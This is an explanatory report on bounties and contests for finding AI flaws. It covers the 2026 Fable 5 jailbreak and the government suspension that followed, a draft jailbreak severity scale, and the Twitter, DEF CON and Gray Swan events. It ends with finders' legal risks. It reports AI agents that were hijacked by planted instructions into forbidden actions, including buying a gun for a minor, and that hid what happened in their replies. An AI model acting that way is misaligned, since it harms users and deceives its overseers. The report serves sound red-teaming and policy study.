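In June 2026 a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor led the US government to restrict two of the company's models. One was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public on June 9. The other, Mythos 5, used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

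Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) says that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

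The next day the government asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A source close to Anthropic told Axios the company had 90 minutes and received no details of the threat, while an official said talks had already gone on for hours. That evening the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, from using either model without its approval. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

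Anthropic and the press agree that Amazon's finding set off the order, but it was probably not the only cause. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over which organizations could use Mythos. Anthropic's reaction also mattered. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request. Sacks denied any connection with an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

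In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities. It later reported that all eight other models it tested on the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Officials, however, maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous capabilities.

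Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to minimize the problem. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who read it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending a system normally ask.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Amazon's report had not come through a bounty, and neither company's biology program would have paid for it. The larger difficulty was that Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate a jailbreak's severity.

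### Scoring a cyber jailbreak

After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates jailbreaks on four factors and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. It also opened a HackerOne program for such jailbreaks of Fable 5 but did not state a reward in its announcements.

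*Capability gain* is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with the tools she already has, including other AI models. The highest score is for help that would speed up an expert's work and could do severe damage. The score is lower if the model gives many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.

*Breadth* is the number of targets, tasks or kinds of attack on which the same method works. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero. Breadth is the factor closest to the biology programs' universality test, but it is measured by degree.

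*Ease of weaponization* measures the work needed to turn a known jailbreak into a running attack. A method that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low.

*Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get the method. A method that is already public gets the full score. The score is zero if finding the method takes months of specialist work or if a trusted finder keeps it confidential.

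Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it, for example, when a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software, or when no fix is likely soon.

The first factor depends on the date. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model and uses it to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a common software component. The gain would have been large in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same answer from the same model would rate CJS-0. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is right, Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0 or close to it.

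Rating a jailbreak by how much it gives an attacker beyond existing tools makes sense for a single decision, because blocking an answer that is available elsewhere protects few people. It works less well as a rule for the whole industry. One vendor with weak safeguards could lower the rating of the same jailbreak at every other vendor, and each could then cite the others as a reason to do nothing.

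The discoverability score goes up when a finder publishes a jailbreak. That makes sense for deciding how fast to respond but not for setting a reward, because if Anthropic paid by the total score, a finder could earn more by making her jailbreak public before reporting it. Even if she reports it confidentially, attackers might still find the same method on their own.

### Whether the restrictions are justified

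The biology programs leave out most of the harm a jailbreak can do. They pay nothing for a method that gets a model to help a stalker, even if it works reliably. Anyone may email a jailbreak to Anthropic under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, but Anthropic doesn't promise to pay for it. The companies have a reasonable case for starting with biology, where one success could kill many people and a rubric can list the facts that matter. It would be harder to write a rubric for manipulation or harassment. But a company may mistake a good result on five or ten biology questions for evidence about its safeguards in general.

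Closed entry also has a drawback, because vetting by experience favors people who resemble those already inside and keeps out some of the newcomers whose fresh approaches Maillart and colleagues credited in public programs. But some of the test material should be protected, because a rubric is effectively an answer key for questions about weapons, and a successful report contains the answers and a method for getting more.

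The questions need less secrecy. Sharma and colleagues describe their ten as safe to share, and in 2025 Anthropic showed eight questions about chemical weapons to anyone who wanted to try. A company could keep its rubrics and the successful answers private while holding regular open rounds with a separate set of questions. This would still be risky, because a member of the public who succeeds has the dangerous answer before the company does.

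Company discretion is the weakest part of the arrangement. Anthropic decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI decides whether a partial success earns anything. The public demonstration used fixed questions, but Anthropic still had to judge which of four complete sets of answers came from a universal method. Its automatic grader also made mistakes, including refusing to grade about 10% of the submissions for one question. A corrected regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Anthropic disclosed these errors and regraded the two participants who had stopped one question short.

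Anthropic could keep its grading rubric secret without having the final say on grades. It could tell finders the passing threshold and their score on each question, and let an outside reviewer who already works with such material settle disputes. Anthropic has already trusted outsiders with access to its classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested versions of them.

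## Contests and bounties for bias and other harms

Most standing bounties exclude bias, which is harder to score than a model's dangerous answer to a biology question. Organizers who wanted outsiders to look for bias or other social harms have usually run contests instead.

A standing bounty has no closing date, and the vendor pays for each report according to its severity. In a contest, everyone works on the same system for the same few days or weeks. Judges score the entries by a common rule and divide a fixed pool of prize money. The organizer knows the maximum cost in advance and can recruit judges who understand the subject. Entrants know that the task is in scope, but a good entry may earn nothing if others do better. Someone who notices a problem after the contest closes may have nowhere to report it.

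### Twitter's image-cropping contest

Twitter used to crop photos with a model that guessed where people would look first. In September 2020 a user showed that it kept cropping Barack Obama out of an image of him and a white politician, as Kayser-Bril recounts in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*. Twitter's own tests confirmed that the model treated some people unfairly. In May 2021 Twitter began to show standard-sized photos uncropped, according to its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

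From July 30 to August 6, 2021, Twitter let anyone examine the model and its code for further biases. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) lists five prizes of $500 to $3,500, totaling $7,000. Four judges reviewed the entries.

An ordinary severity rating doesn't suit a bad crop, because no attacker gains anything and one badly cropped photo hardly matters. The harm comes from millions of crops that all leave out the same sort of person. Twitter's scoring rubric therefore gave points for unintentional harm, which could result when a well-meaning user posted an ordinary picture, as well as intentional harm, which required someone to design an image that exploited the model (The Verge Today, *Twitter image cropping algorithm bias competition bounty def con*). Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* also asked for quantitative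 and qualitative methods, so entrants had to measure a pattern and argue that it mattered.

The second step is much harder to score. One entry, *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report*, tested the model on photographs labeled by household income. It found that the model favored cheap rooms but expensive objects, and it listed the possible harms as stereotyping, erasure, under-representation and damage to reputation. Another person could reproduce these results, but the two preferences are opposite, so a judge still has to decide whom they harm and how badly.

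The top prize in Twitter's contest went to an entry showing that the company's image-cropping model favored slimmer people and lighter skin, according to DesignTAXI's *Twitter Pays User $3,500 For Showing Its AI Favors Slimmer People*. Other winners showed that the model cropped out elderly and disabled people, preferred Latin to Arabic script, and favored emoji with light skin. The contest cost Twitter $7,000 and revealed a wider range of biases than earlier tests, which had concentrated on race and gender.

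It was also easy for Twitter to be open about its cropping system, because it was already giving up automatic cropping. The contest doesn't show how a company would respond to evidence against a system it wanted to keep. If a report of bias arrived outside the contest, Twitter closed it as "not applicable".

### Set challenges at DEF CON, and a bounty from a customer

The next large event, at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, tested chatbots. 2,244 people exchanged an average of about 74 messages each with models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Entrants worked through 20 set challenges, such as getting a chatbot to state made-up facts, repeat racial stereotypes or reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret, as described in Michigan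 Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). In another, entrants had to make the chatbot claim to be a licensed therapist or legal adviser.

Set challenges avoid most arguments about scope because the organizers have already decided what counts as a failure. They also limit entrants to harms the organizers thought of, whereas Twitter's open question brought in the entry about Arabic script. Set challenges don't show how common a failure is, either. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses* notes that stories of chatbots going wrong usually lack this information, and that the event's final report did not claim to give a definitive answer. Entrants were trying to cause failures, so the number they caused depended on their skill and patience as well as on the model.

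The US Defense Department announced two bias bounties in January 2024. The first ran from January 29 to February 27 and covered open-source chatbots. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that ConductorAI and Bugcrowd oversaw the bounty, which was meant to show how bias might affect the department's own uses of AI. Prizes depended on how the two companies scored entries. Entrants did not need an extensive coding background, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD AI Office Launches Bounty Program to Detect LLM Bias* (2024).

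The department was a potential customer for these models, not their maker. That makes harm easier to define, because the judges can consider what a bias would do in a particular job. A chatbot that prefers some names to others does little damage when it drafts a party invitation, but it could do a lot when it sorts personnel files. A customer can also act on a report that the model's maker ignores, by choosing another model or by not using this one for personnel files.

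### Flaw reports on an open model

DEF CON's 2024 event came closest to an ordinary bounty for harms that involve no break-in. Entrants tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a model that screened for harmful requests and answers. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event from the judges' side. In two days, 495 people filed 200 reports, and the organizers paid $7,400 of a $10,000 pool.

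The organizers gave entrants a *model card*, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs, rather than a list of forbidden outputs. They deliberately filled the card with claims that OLMo could not meet. A report had to show that the model's behavior contradicted the card. Judges asked whether the problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and violated the card.

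Most entrants first submitted single jailbreaks, as they would have reported software bugs. The judges rejected these because one failure might be bad luck. After complaints, the judges offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Entrants then mass-produced jailbreaks at $50 each, and the judges stopped paying the lower reward for them at the end of the first day.

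One security engineer objected to both decisions but kept going. He earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid, including two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that vendors keep a small reward for single examples but limit how many one person can collect. That seems right for newcomers, who otherwise work for hours without learning whether their approach is working.

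### Proving a statistical flaw

A single bad output proves little if the model's documentation already allows for some. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by one of the winners, reports that OLMo's model card stated that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A model that only just meets this standard answers one such question in 20, so someone who asks 20 has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one answered.

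The winner asks whether a 90% refusal rate for toxic questions about left-handed people would justify changing the card. Suppose a finder writes 200 different questions of this kind and the model answers 20 of them. If it really answered only 5%, she would expect about ten answers. The chance of 20 or more is

Σ C(200, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(200−k), for k from 20 to 200, ≈ 0.3%.

Here C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions get an answer. The result is strong evidence that the promised 95% refusal rate is wrong for her questions. The 95% confidence interval for the actual rate is about 85% to 93%.

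If she had asked only 20 questions and received two answers, the refusal rate would also have been 90%. But a model that refuses 95% of such questions on average would still answer two or more out of 20 in 26% of tests, so the smaller test would provide very little evidence that the model's true refusal rate is below 95%.

Repeating the same questions doesn't solve the problem. Suppose she asks 20 questions ten times each, and two of them get an answer every time while the other 18 never do. She again has 20 failures out of 200, but she has found only two bad questions out of 20. The organizers asked the CSET winner for 20 different prompts, which tests whether the failure is general, and the higher tier required hundreds of samples, which tests whether it is stable.

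She can also mislead the judges, or herself, by searching for a bad result. If she tries 200 questions on each of 100 groups, and the model has a 95% chance of refusing each question regardless of group, she still has about a 23% chance of finding at least one group with 20 or more failures. The event's software recorded every prompt and answer, so entrants could not hide the tests the model passed. A finder without such a log could retest her worst group with new questions.

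Even a perfect test may not contradict the card, because an average of 95% over all minority groups does not mean 95% for each one. If left-handed people were the subject of 1% of the questions, a 90% refusal rate on those questions would lower the average by only 0.05 percentage points. Disguised questions raise a similar problem, because they are harder to catch than the plain ones a vendor may have used in its own tests. The vendor has to state in the card which questions the percentage covers before anyone can prove it wrong.

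The failure rate also depends on how the organizers set up the system. While reading the reports, McGregor and colleagues discovered that OLMo could still answer a flagged request, because the software only asked it again with added instructions to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, so some entrants had measured a weakness in this setup rather than in either model alone.

The same method would work for the biased hiring score discussed earlier if the vendor states that an applicant's name does not affect the score. Without such a statement, the finder could prove that scores differ by name but might have no documented promise to compare that result with.

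### Changing the model or changing the card

The CSET winner won the prize for the best single report, which was about legal advice. The winner noticed that OLMo's model card did not rule out this use, asked the model about laws that do not exist, and received confident summaries of them. In response, the organizers added a warning to the card. McGregor and colleagues say the warning substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat two real incidents in which lawyers cited invented cases in court filings.

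That claim is too optimistic. A warning helps a company deciding whether to build a legal product on OLMo, but a hurried lawyer using someone else's chatbot will probably never see the model card. The model still invents laws after the change. A vendor could also avoid valid reports by promising very little, and real companies have no reason to copy the event's extravagant claims.

McGregor and colleagues distinguish two ways to write such documentation. A vendor can allow all uses except those it has found to be unsafe, or it can list the uses it supports and treat all others as unsupported. Listing supported uses shows customers more clearly what the vendor has tested, but it also leaves more harms outside the documentation. Customers are in the best position to correct this, because they can refuse to buy a hiring or medical product if the seller won't state an error rate.

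### The agent contests

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security tools, regularly runs contests as part of its business. Its agent competition ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* lists a prize pool of $171,800 from the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In one job, attackers tried to make a shopping assistant buy a gun even though it had information that its user was 14. The tools were simulated, so successful attacks did no damage.

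Each scenario specified the forbidden result in advance, which let an automated judge rule on most entries quickly. Entrants could appeal to human experts. There were prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first to break a model. Paying for the number of successes rewards people who repeat one trick, while a prize for the first success gives them a reason to try something new.

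Entrants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly, instructions planted in outside data worked much more often than direct requests, and more capable models were not reliably safer. The sponsors paid less than $3 per success, compared with a minimum of $250 in OpenAI's Safety program. The real difference in cost is smaller, because many successes were close variants that a standing program would have rejected as duplicates.

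A smaller follow-up contest focused on planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 entrants competed for $40,000 over three weeks and attacked 13 models. In most scenarios an attack had to pass two checks. A program determined whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid what had happened. The organizers chose a passing score of 7 based on earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data.

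All 13 models failed at least sometimes, and attacks succeeded more than ten times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant. To make the comparison fairer, the organizers hid the models' names and varied their order for each entrant. Similar numbers of people attacked most models. The rates are a poor guide to everyday danger because entrants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, information that real attackers usually lack. A few skilled people also affected the results disproportionately. Entrants needed only one success to score, a much lower standard of proof than OpenAI's 50% rule for hijacks.

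Gray Swan has run this contest so often that it now resembles a standing program with changing tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to tools in a working product. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge on October 20, 2026, and called its prize pool the largest ever.

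### Who takes part and who decides

The Algorithmic Justice League, a nonprofit that campaigns against harm from AI, studied bounties for such harm before most of these contests took place. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* (January 2022), Kenway, François and colleagues drew on interviews with people who ran bounty platforms and programs, and included a case study of Twitter's contest. They warned against copying security bounties unchanged, but did not reject the idea of bounties for harm.

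Their first concern is who takes part. A few platforms dominate the business, and their contributors are not very diverse. Organizers who recruit mainly programmers will miss people who know a harm from experience, and may come to treat every problem as needing a technical fix. The contests have a mixed record. Organizers flew 220 students from 18 states to the 2023 DEF CON event, and the Defense Department opened its bounty to people who couldn't code much. But on the second day of the 2024 event, the judges required reports in English because they had trouble grading Japanese and Korean, which would have made it hard to submit evidence of a harm that appears only in Korean. By contrast, Twitter gave its third prize to someone who tested its algorithm with bilingual memes.

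Opening contests to a wider range of people makes judging harder. McGregor and colleagues found that some outputs were illegal or taboo in one culture and celebrated in another, and they suspect that judging was manageable partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. A company may be able to judge only some kinds of report competently, which is a fair reason to run separate contests with different judges, but not to keep inviting the same people.

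The companies under scrutiny pay the platforms, and Kenway and colleagues say this tends to influence decisions such as whether a report can become public. A company that writes the scoring rule can also leave out the harms it would find most expensive to repair. Smith (2022) reports in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* that Kenway and colleagues recommend that programs guarantee some form of public disclosure.

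The obvious reply is that the contest can achieve something only if the company accepts the definition of harm, because only the company can change the product. The 2024 event was a partial compromise. Its judges had to apply claims that anyone could read, though those claims came from the organizers. Letting people from affected groups help write the rubric, and publishing it before the contest, would do more. Kayser-Bril took Twitter's contest as a sign of how powerless regulators were. A regulator that could demand access to a system would not have to wait for the company to hold a contest.

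The third concern is pay. Kenway and colleagues regard many of these programs as a form of outsourcing, with compensation that ranges "from nothing to uncertain to incomplete". Twitter awarded prizes to at most five entries, regardless of how many people searched. Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* describes a 23-year-old security engineer who earned $10,000 in nearly a year on Gray Swan's platform after entering more than 1,000 challenges, which is less than $10 per challenge. Gray Swan uses the entrants' attacks to train the products it sells, and investors recently valued the company at $200 million.

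Contests that offer only prizes are defensible for hobbyists. Nobody has to enter, this engineer had a good job and started for fun, and the users who exposed Twitter's cropping in 2020 received nothing. The defense is weaker when a company needs to know how its system treats disabled people or tenants with dark skin, because it is then asking people for knowledge they gained by being treated badly and offering only a chance of a prize. Paying a modest fee for every serious entry, with prizes for the best, would cost more, but entrants would not bear the whole risk.

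Even a well-paid contest rewards the person who finds a flaw, not the person harmed by it. The Algorithmic Justice League's Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project became its *CRASH Project*, which tries to get reports to someone who can help, such as a lawyer, journalist or community organizer. One of its examples is a tenant locked out of their home because facial recognition software works poorly on Black faces.

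## Legal risk and protection for finders

People who enter a contest have the organizer's permission to attack the system, but someone who tests a chatbot on her own initiative may not. Good intentions protect her less than she might expect. The most likely penalty is a suspended account. Lawsuits and prosecutions are rarer but would be far more serious.

### Suspended accounts and broken contracts

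Most commercial AI models require an account, and anyone who opens one accepts the vendor's terms of service. These include a usage policy that generally forbids users to seek certain kinds of output, including much that is legal. A finder who gets a chatbot to write hate speech in order to report the flaw has therefore broken her contract, and the vendor can close her account or sue her.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven AI companies. They knew of people who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest, most often at Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, who had found that its image generator plagiarized existing work. The artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and had trouble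 opening new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Longpre and colleagues withhold the details of most other cases to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't check whether the companies had better reasons for those suspensions.

An appeal is the main protection against a mistaken suspension. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies they reviewed: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of how they enforced their policies. Without an explanation, a finder can't show that the prompt that got her suspended was part of a test.

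The fear of losing an account also affects what people choose to study. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers pick milder attacks, or test text when images would reveal more, and share sensitive results only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already do such research, so it leaves out anyone who gave up and can't show how much research the policies prevent.

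A vendor would often have little reason to sue a finder for breach of contract, since a few hundred test prompts cause almost no financial loss. But a threatening letter costs little to send, and the finder may need a lawyer to answer it. Midjourney's terms warned users that if they knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You." The license for Meta's Llama 2 model ended the rights of users who used the model's output in certain intellectual property lawsuits. Both terms discourage people from gathering evidence that a model copies protected work.

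### Computer-misuse law in the United States

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the second prohibition, ruling that people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they merely use the access they have for a forbidden purpose.

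That ruling helps a finder who types a forbidden request into a chatbot she pays for, because she is using access the vendor sold her. It helps much less if she prompts an AI agent to fetch another customer's files. Jailbreaks that reveal a vendor's hidden instructions to its model fall between these cases, since a court might or might not treat those instructions as an area closed to users. The law dates from the 1980s, and judges have had few chances to apply it to systems whose restrictions people can bypass with ordinary language.

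When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss part of the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit, it accused the newspaper, which had tested its model, of hacking its products to obtain evidence. OpenAI was defending itself, not suing under the computer-misuse law, but a finder without a newspaper's lawyers would have reason to worry about a similar accusation.

The main protection against federal prosecution is a charging policy that the Justice Department adopted in May 2022. CyberScoop described it in 2026 as a decision to stop seeking criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to promote security or safety. A person who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify.

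The Justice Department's policy against prosecuting good-faith security research would probably cover a finder who changes an invoice number to check for a leak. It less clearly covers someone who tests a hiring model for racial bias, because an unfair score is not obviously a security flaw. The policy binds only federal prosecutors, so a vendor can still sue and a state can still prosecute under its own law. The department can also change the policy without approval from Congress.

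### The UK's proposed defense

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access to computer material a crime. Access is authorized if the person entitled to control it has consented, so a vendor's published permission can protect a finder. A finder without permission has no public-interest defense. Police once came to the door of Simon Whittaker, a Belfast security consultant, after someone wrongly connected his research with the 2017 WannaCry attack, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

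Campaigners have spent years trying to change this. According to the CyberUp Campaign, an industry group that wants a defense written into the Act, sponsors of amendments to three bills withdrew those amendments in 2025 and early 2026. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a defense for researchers who spot and share vulnerabilities. In the King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out its plans for new laws, the government included reform of the Act in a National Security Bill.

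The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reports, citing people the government had briefed, that the planned defense would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems. Researchers would have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, do the tests themselves, and stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability. About 300 people hold the accreditation, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 who work in the sector.

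Such a defense would be close to useless for AI flaws, because typing prompts into a chatbot is not scanning. The duty to stop would also prevent a finder from collecting the evidence vendors demand. OpenAI's safety program accepts a hijack only if it works at least half the time, which a finder cannot show after stopping at the first success. The proposal leaves open whether an accredited person who has an AI agent do the testing counts as having done it herself.

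The government worries that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. The Record's sources reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have not reported trouble convicting criminals. This is useful evidence, though a count of failed prosecutions would be stronger. The Home Office said it was still refining the plans. *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, a Cabinet Office release published after the King's Speech, still referred to the National Security Bill as the way to introduce future measures.

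Portugal bases legal protection on what a researcher does. A 2025 decree, described in Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), exempts good-faith security work from punishment if the researcher acts only to find vulnerabilities and reports them immediately. The researcher must not install malware or overload the system, and must delete, within ten days of the repair, any data obtained. Anyone can meet these conditions, whereas the British plan would exclude most hobbyists and many bounty hunters however carefully they worked. Jen Ellis, who advises the British government on cyber policy, told The Record that requirements like those in the British plan "criminalise the individual, not the act." Portugal's rule covers only work on vulnerabilities, so someone who tests a model for bias could not safely rely on it.

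### Copyright law and the exemption refused in 2024

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about copied films and music, but copyright also covers software. A vendor might argue that a jailbreak bypasses a measure protecting its model. It is uncertain whether a court would agree, because a jailbreak usually changes what the model writes without giving the finder a copy of it.

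Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt some activities from the ban, on the advice of the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research. Researchers can rely on the exemption without permission when they work on a device they lawfully acquired, but they need the owner's or operator's permission to work on someone else's computer. Most people reach the leading AI models through the vendor's servers, so the exemption helps them only if the vendor approves.

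In 2023 the Copyright Office received a petition for a new exemption from Section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted the exemption to cover red teaming more generally, meaning simulated attacks to find harmful behavior as well as security flaws. The chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee also urged the Office to protect AI safety research. The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024. The Copyright Office had concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201, so an exemption would not remove them.

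The Office was right that a copyright exemption cannot restore a suspended account. But an exemption would still have helped finders who fear both suspension and a copyright claim, and the refusal leaves them without a ready defense if a vendor brings such a claim. The refusal did not make red teaming illegal, since the Office never decided that jailbreaks violate the ban. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

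Criminal liability under Section 1201 requires a willful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. A bounty is financial gain, so a finder who is hoping for one might face a greater risk of criminal liability than one who isn't. If the vendor authorized the testing, this risk largely disappears for the vendor's own copyrighted works.

### Images that are illegal to make

Good faith is no general defense to offenses involving child sexual abuse material. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, possess or distribute such images. These are often called strict-liability offenses. The term is slightly inaccurate because the person must know what the material is, but her reasons do not matter. A finder who asks an image generator for abuse images to test its filter knows what she may receive, so she could be liable.

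Finders have very little legal protection. A person charged with possession has a defense if she had fewer than three images and promptly either destroyed them or reported them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This defense might protect someone who came across an image by accident, but it would not cover systematic testing, and it does not apply to producing or distributing the material. The vendor cannot protect the finder either, because it has no power to permit the crime.

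Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear rules, and where appropriate safe harbors, for testing whether models produce illegal content. They add that reliable protection may need a statute. In November 2025 the British government proposed to let authorized AI developers and child-protection organizations test models for such content. Limiting permission to a few named bodies makes more sense here than for ordinary security research, because the test itself can create the harmful material. An independent finder who suspects this kind of flaw should report the suspicion and leave the testing to others.

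### A promise not to sue and a promise of access

For most other flaws, vendors can themselves remove much of the legal risk to finders. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, few had done so, according to a memo by the Federation of American Scientists. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor. Longpre and colleagues drafted two promises that companies could adopt.

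The first is a *legal safe harbor*, a vendor's promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. The vendor declares the research authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up claims under copyright law's ban on bypassing access controls, and waives the parts of its terms that would forbid the testing. If someone else sues the finder, the vendor will make it known that the finder acted in good faith.

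The second is a *technical safe harbor*, a promise of continued access. The vendor makes reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, even if the research may hurt the vendor's interests. It also offers independent review of applications for access and a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and it restores any account it suspended wrongly.

In return, the finder tests only systems in scope, reports flaws promptly and usually keeps the details private for 90 days. If she comes across other people's data, she stops, reports it and deletes her copies. These duties are common in software bug bounties, but here the testing may also cover any behavior the usage policy forbids, including hate speech and dangerous advice.

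A finder needs a vendor to promise both not to sue her and not to close her account, because either promise alone leaves her exposed to the other penalty. A vendor that promises only not to sue can still close her account halfway through a test, which prevents her from completing the repeated runs needed to prove the flaw or checking whether a fix worked. A vendor that promises only to keep her account open can still threaten legal action after she finishes the test.

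The earlier formula for a finder's choice shows how the two risks add up. In that example, reporting was worth $500 before subtracting the expected legal loss, L. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of losing an account, which would cost her $3,000 in interrupted work, and a 1% chance of a lawsuit that would cost $60,000. Each contributes $600, so

L = 0.20 × $3,000 + 0.01 × $60,000 = $1,200.

The project is then worth −$700. If one promise completely removes the risk it covers, the project is still worth −$100. With both promises, it is worth $500. The numbers are invented, but they show how a vendor could make a promise that looks generous without changing anyone's decision.

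Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to provide access, one of which is for universities or nonprofits to vet people and let them use the organization's own keys. The vendor can trace misuse to the organization, which is responsible for it. Meta has used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. With this approach, the vendor doesn't have to judge every applicant, but it could exclude talented amateurs who have no institution, and the vendor might choose only friendly partners.

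The second way is to let finders appeal a suspension, with published criteria and outcomes. Appeals are open to people without connections, but they help only after access has been interrupted. The two ways work best together, with advance approval for planned studies and appeals for people who find a flaw by accident.

### Whether abusers could claim the same shelter

Abusers are unlikely to gain legal protection just by calling themselves researchers, because the protection depends on what they did, and a court can examine that afterward. Someone who sold stolen data or never reported a flaw would have trouble showing that they had followed the disclosure rules. Longpre and colleagues cite an argument from earlier work on social media research that such protection would not increase malicious use.

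The argument is weaker for continued access, because a suspension is meant to stop harm quickly, while a lawsuit comes after the harm. If a vendor had to leave every self-described researcher's account open until a panel had considered the case, an abuser could keep doing harm in the meantime. It is safer to suspend the account first and review the case quickly, though an honest finder would lose some days of work.

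Appeal reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose a vendor suspends 1,000 accounts, of which ten belong to genuine finders and 990 to abusers. All ten finders appeal, and so do 99 of the abusers. If reviewers accept every genuine appeal and 5% of the false ones, they restore about 15 accounts, about a third of which belong to abusers.

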